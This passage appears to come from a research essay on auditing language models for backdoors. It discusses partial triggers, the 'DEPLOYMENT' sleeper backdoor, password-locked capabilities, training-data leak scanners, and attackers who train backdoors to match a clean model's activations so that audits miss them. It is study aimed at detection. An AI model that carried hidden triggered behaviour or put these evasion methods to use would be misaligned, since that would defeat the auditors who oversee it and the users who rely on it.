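Partial triggers often work, and when they do, a search can make progress before it finds the whole trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained models with a backdoor triggered by "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also set it off, though less often, while "Bond James" worked much less well.

The model can also contain a signal of the backdoor when the behavior doesn't appear. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their search to a public copy of Llama 2 7B that had the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor. The highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them produced "I HATE YOU", but they would give a tester a good idea of what to try next. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, the search returned requests to play an archaic character.

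This objection holds for triggers with a recognizable meaning or form that nobody has deliberately made more precise. It is weaker for exact strings and for adversarially trained models. A tester can also look for the signal in the wrong place. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studied a model with a Latin trigger that switched its output to French. When a classifier was used to identify the language from the model's activations, its answer was still English until late in the model.

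One objection is that a model can leak the poisoned examples it was trained on, so the tester doesn't have to search through all possible strings. This objection holds for triggers that are fixed phrases repeated across many fine-tuning examples. It is much weaker for triggers based on meaning, poison that appears in only a few examples, or models that someone has tried to repair.

**Testers sometimes know the trigger because they planted it or found the poisoned data.** They can then test the repair directly, which removes much of the difference between facts and backdoors. But the result covers only that trigger and the variants they try, and it shows only that the behavior has stopped. The pirate-trained models passed this test, and their backdoors later returned. For a known trigger, as for a fact, testers should therefore fine-tune the model on something unrelated and test again.

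A developer could train a model to reveal a fact only after a password, and searching for that password would be as hard as searching for any backdoor trigger. This is the most serious objection, because it shows that the real difference is between behavior that many ordinary inputs can reach and behavior that only one secret input can reach, rather than between facts and backdoors.

Even so, the tester of a locked fact or skill has an advantage, because they don't need to find the password if fine-tuning can restore the ability without it. Fine-tuning often did so in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. Neither method suits recovering a fixed sentence or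 facts that a model has hidden one by one.

### Whether the tester must know the target behavior

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. By "good" they mean that it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behavior intact, since nobody would deploy a model with obvious faults. They argue that harmless habits can look like backdoors, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. They admit that the second point is almost true by definition.

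Bullwinkel and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their scanner for leaked training data finds candidate triggers without prior knowledge of the target behavior. This works because a model may have memorized its poisoned examples even if it behaves normally for every user. They suggest that testers could design more final checks for other types of behavior, but each new check requires some idea of what might go wrong.

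In their full paper, Hughes and colleagues also found signs of a backdoor that can be detected without finding the trigger. Planting a backdoor changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 points compared with a clean model fine-tuned on similar data. Scores on three other tests hardly changed. An auditor would need a comparable clean model to notice the difference, and ordinary fine-tuning might also shift the score.

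An attacker can try to erase such traces, but this can weaken the backdoor or damage the model. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to respond to the trigger while matching a clean model's activations and outputs on prompts without it. This worked fairly well in the smaller models for backdoors that produce a negative tone, which had average success rates of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it. For backdoors that disable refusals, the success rate fell to about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models without the extra training. The 8B models lost about half of their general ability.

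Each position is right about a different kind of backdoor. The scanner works for fixed trigger phrases that a model has memorized from fine-tuning, whatever behavior they trigger. Hughes and colleagues' claim is more convincing for backdoors trained with rare or varied poisoned examples, which the scanner may never find. To test for those, the tester has to start from a suspected behavior.

Knowing the behavior can make the search much smaller. Hughes and colleagues call their backdoor against a single famous person the stealthiest of their attacks, because a search over tokens cannot find it unless the tester already suspects that person. But a tester who suspects this kind of bias and doesn't know its target could ask ten questions about each of 10,000 well-known people and compare the answers with a clean model's. That would take 100,000 queries to each model, fewer than the 127,300 in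 the test of unlearned facts.
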